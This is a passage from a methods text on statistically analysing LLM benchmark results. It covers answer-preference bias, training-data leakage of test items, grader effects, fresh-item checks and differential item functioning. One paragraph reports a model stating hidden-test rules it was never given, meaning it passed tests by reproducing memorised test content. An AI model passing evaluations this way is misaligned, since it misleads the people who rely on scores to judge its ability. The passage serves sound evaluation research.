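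In several tasks, items close together on the map had the same correct answer. The navigation task, for example, split into a group of 145 items whose answer is "No" and a group of 105 whose answer is "Yes". The results of individual models explain this pattern. On Web of Lies, a set of yes/no logic puzzles, a model named BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Each model probably gave the same answer every time, although their scores of 49% and 51% alone would suggest random guessing. This is an inference, because the data record only whether each answer was right.

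Luo and colleagues then added a term for how well each model does on items with each of 41 correct answers, and calculated the models' ranks with and without it. Two models with nearly equal scores moved hundreds of places in opposite directions:

| | Phi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 5,761 | 3,253 | 3,239 |
| Average contribution of the answer term, in log-odds | +0.84 | −1.30 |
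| Rank with the answer term | 396 | 344 |
| Rank without it | 814 | 97 |

The ranks use average log-odds, so Phi can rank below DeepSeek in the third row despite having more correct answers. Their total scores differed only slightly, but the two models' results differed on many items (exactly one model was right on 2,158).

These are extreme cases, and half of the models moved by 61 places or fewer. The result also depends on how the answer term is built. When Luo and colleagues let answer preferences differ between tasks, half of the models moved by 22 places or fewer, and the ranks without the term were 615 for Phi and 229 for DeepSeek. An answer term may also remove real ability, because questions whose answer is "No" can require different reasoning from those whose answer is "Yes".

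A separate experiment suggests that the adjusted ranks may not be the true ones. Luo and colleagues scored models on the same multiple-choice questions by the probability of the option's letter and by the probability of its text. Items with the same correct answer clustered more strongly with letter scoring. But estimating and removing the letter effects made the ranking less similar to the one from text scoring without letters. Among 17 models, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

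A change in answer preference between releases can distort a comparison of successive versions. A version that always answers "Yes" scores 49% on Web of Lies but would score 70% on a test where 70% of the correct answers are "Yes". Answer preference changed between the OpenAI releases that judged grammar in Dentella and colleagues' study, and this didn't affect the overall scores only because the study used equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

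The best protection against a preference for certain answer letters is to balance the correct answers across letters and shuffle the options between runs. Shuffling also separates the effect of the letter from that of the question's content. If the data have a column `key` with the letter of the correct answer, the term `(1 | version:key)` estimates how much each version's success depends on that letter.

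### When an item gets easier for one version

Suppose the items of a benchmark leak into the training data of a new version and become easier for it by λ in log-odds. The equation for that version is then

log-odds of *p* = β_0 + (β_v + λ) + u_t + w_i

If every item leaked equally, the answers would depend on ability β_v and leakage λ only through their sum, β_v + λ, and the published coefficient would be that sum. Adding items from the same benchmark would make the estimate of the sum more precise but could not separate ability from leakage.

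A partial leak has a similar effect. Suppose a successor to 2.5 Flash is no more capable but has memorised a random fifth of the Gemini benchmark. 2.5 Flash solved 351 items and failed 77, so the successor would solve about 15 more, or 366 in total. Because the coefficients follow the total scores, we can interpolate between 2.5 Flash, with a coefficient of 1.69, and 2.5 Pro, which solved 371 items and has a coefficient of 2.32. This gives the successor a coefficient of about 2.16. Its apparent gain of 0.47 would match the gain from 3.0 Flash to 3.1 Pro.

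Real leaks do not always lead to perfect recall. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled test with one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete benchmarks. The second copy averaged only 53% on those benchmarks, 10.8 percentage points higher than the first. The leak added 18 points on one mathematics competition and nothing on another, so λ can differ greatly between tests.

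Leaks are also common. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that 27.7% of MMLU entries are contaminated in DCLM-baseline, a large web-text collection used to train language models. Newer benchmarks are initially clean in older collections, so the risk of leaks grows with each model version trained on more recent text.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives more direct evidence from four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. An item counted as leaked if the model wrote out another test question in full, with its correct answer, that was nowhere in the input. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with the leaked items marked wrong:

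| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (hard science), leaked | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

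Marking every leaked item wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last, but this is harsh because a model might have solved many of those items anyway. With a mixed model, an analyst can instead delete the leaked items only for the model that memorised them. The item intercepts still account for the difficulty of those items, using the other models' answers. This works when a model has memorised a modest share of the items, but hardly any of HumanEval would remain for ERNIE.

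ERNIE reproduced a third of GPQA but less than 0.1% of ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions. This also casts some doubt on the claim in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) that easy items are more likely to leak, which would make hard items the most trustworthy. Entire test sets may leak together, regardless of difficulty.

Leakage can also differ between successive versions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that on 9 of 63 computer tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from hidden tests that were in neither its instructions nor the files it had read. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. In a music task, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test would check, although the instructions gave none. An automatic judge identified these cases, so the counts are approximate.

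Changing graders between versions affects the regression in the same way as a leak. Patel and colleagues had five language models grade the same answers, and the average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points, which is larger than four of the five differences between successive Gemini versions. If one grader had scored the older version and a more lenient one the newer version, the version coefficient would include the difference between graders. Patel and colleagues include a separate term for each grader, which works because all five graded the same answers. If the answers were saved, it is even simpler to have one grader rescore every version.

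### Checks with fresh items

To separate a leak from an improvement, both versions need to answer some items that neither could have seen. Suppose the results are:

| | Old items | Fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | 70% | 60% |
| Newer version | 85% | 65% |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The fresh items are harder for both versions, but the extra difficulty cancels out of each gain. The newer version's gain is 0.67 larger on the old items than on the fresh ones, which estimates λ if only the newer version was trained on the old items. In R, the formula is `correct ~ version * fresh + (1 | test) + (1 | item)`, and the interaction estimates the difference between the two gains.

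A drop from old to new items in a single model is much weaker evidence of leakage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats a comparison between 89 programming tasks and altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both models may have overfitted to the originals, or the altered tasks may simply be harder, just as larger numbers made some GSM-Symbolic variants harder. The two drops differ by 2.5 points, and with 89 tasks that difference could easily be chance.

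*Test of Time* (2025) describes studies that take another approach, comparing questions released before and after a model's training cutoff. When two versions have different cutoffs, only questions released after the later cutoff are new to both. The Gemini memory tests could avoid the problem entirely, because a program can generate new strings for every release.

Fresh items will not give exactly the same results as old ones, even without a leak. GIM has 615 public problems and 205 private ones, but the developers kept all 820 private until they had tested the models. Ability estimates from the two sets still differed by 0.13 on the log-odds scale for the median model and by about 0.45 at the 95th percentile. Patel and colleagues plan to investigate a future model only when its gap exceeds twice the gap's standard error.

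### Differential item functioning

Without fresh items, an analyst can look for old items on which a new version does better than its overall ability predicts. This is a search for differential item functioning. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, used the following regression for each item:

log-odds = β_0 + β_1*R* + β_2*G* + β_3*RG*

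*R* is the respondent's score on all the other items, and *G* is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β_2 is not zero, the item favours one group among respondents with the same score. If β_3 is not zero, the size of that advantage depends on the score. An older method, the Mantel-Haenszel test, sorts respondents into bands by score, compares the groups within each band and combines the results into one odds ratio. Testers usually call a ratio moderate if it is above 1.5 or below 1/1.5, and large if it is above 2 or below 1/2.

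To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. Mantel-Haenszel still flagged many items at least once. The regression flagged none on a university entrance exam, but repeatedly flagged three items on a chemistry test. All three barely correlated with the rest of the test, so low discrimination can look like differential functioning. The check cannot detect errors caused by treating 20 runs from each of six chatbots as 120 separate respondents, because the students who replaced them were independent.

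Zeinfeld and colleagues note that leaked items may show up as items that favour chatbots. But an item can favour a group for many other reasons. Paquin and Jain compared three model families against a baseline of Meta's Llama models and found moderate or large differences on 30% to 45% of MMLU items. Leaks are unlikely to explain most of these.

The method also misses a leak that makes every item easier for a version by the same amount, because it compares each item with the others. When many items leak, they inflate the score used for matching, which can make clean items look unusually hard for the new version. Testers reduce this distortion by removing the flagged items from the matching score and repeating the analysis. With only one run of each version, a single item has too few answers for any such test, so the analyst has to compare groups of items, as in the regression with `version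 * fresh`.

Differential functioning affects close comparisons most. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, compared pairs of models from different families on five benchmarks. From each benchmark, they kept the half of the items with the smallest differences between families, preserving the mix of topics and difficulty. The overall rankings hardly changed, but among pairs within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% switched order on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% for random halves with the same mix. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the rate was no higher than for random halves.

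No family gained consistently from the selection, and Zheng and Yang do not treat the removed items as unfair. On the same four benchmarks, near-ties between models of the same family also switched order about 10 percentage points more often than with random halves. A lead of less than one point, even between related versions, may therefore depend on which items the benchmark includes.
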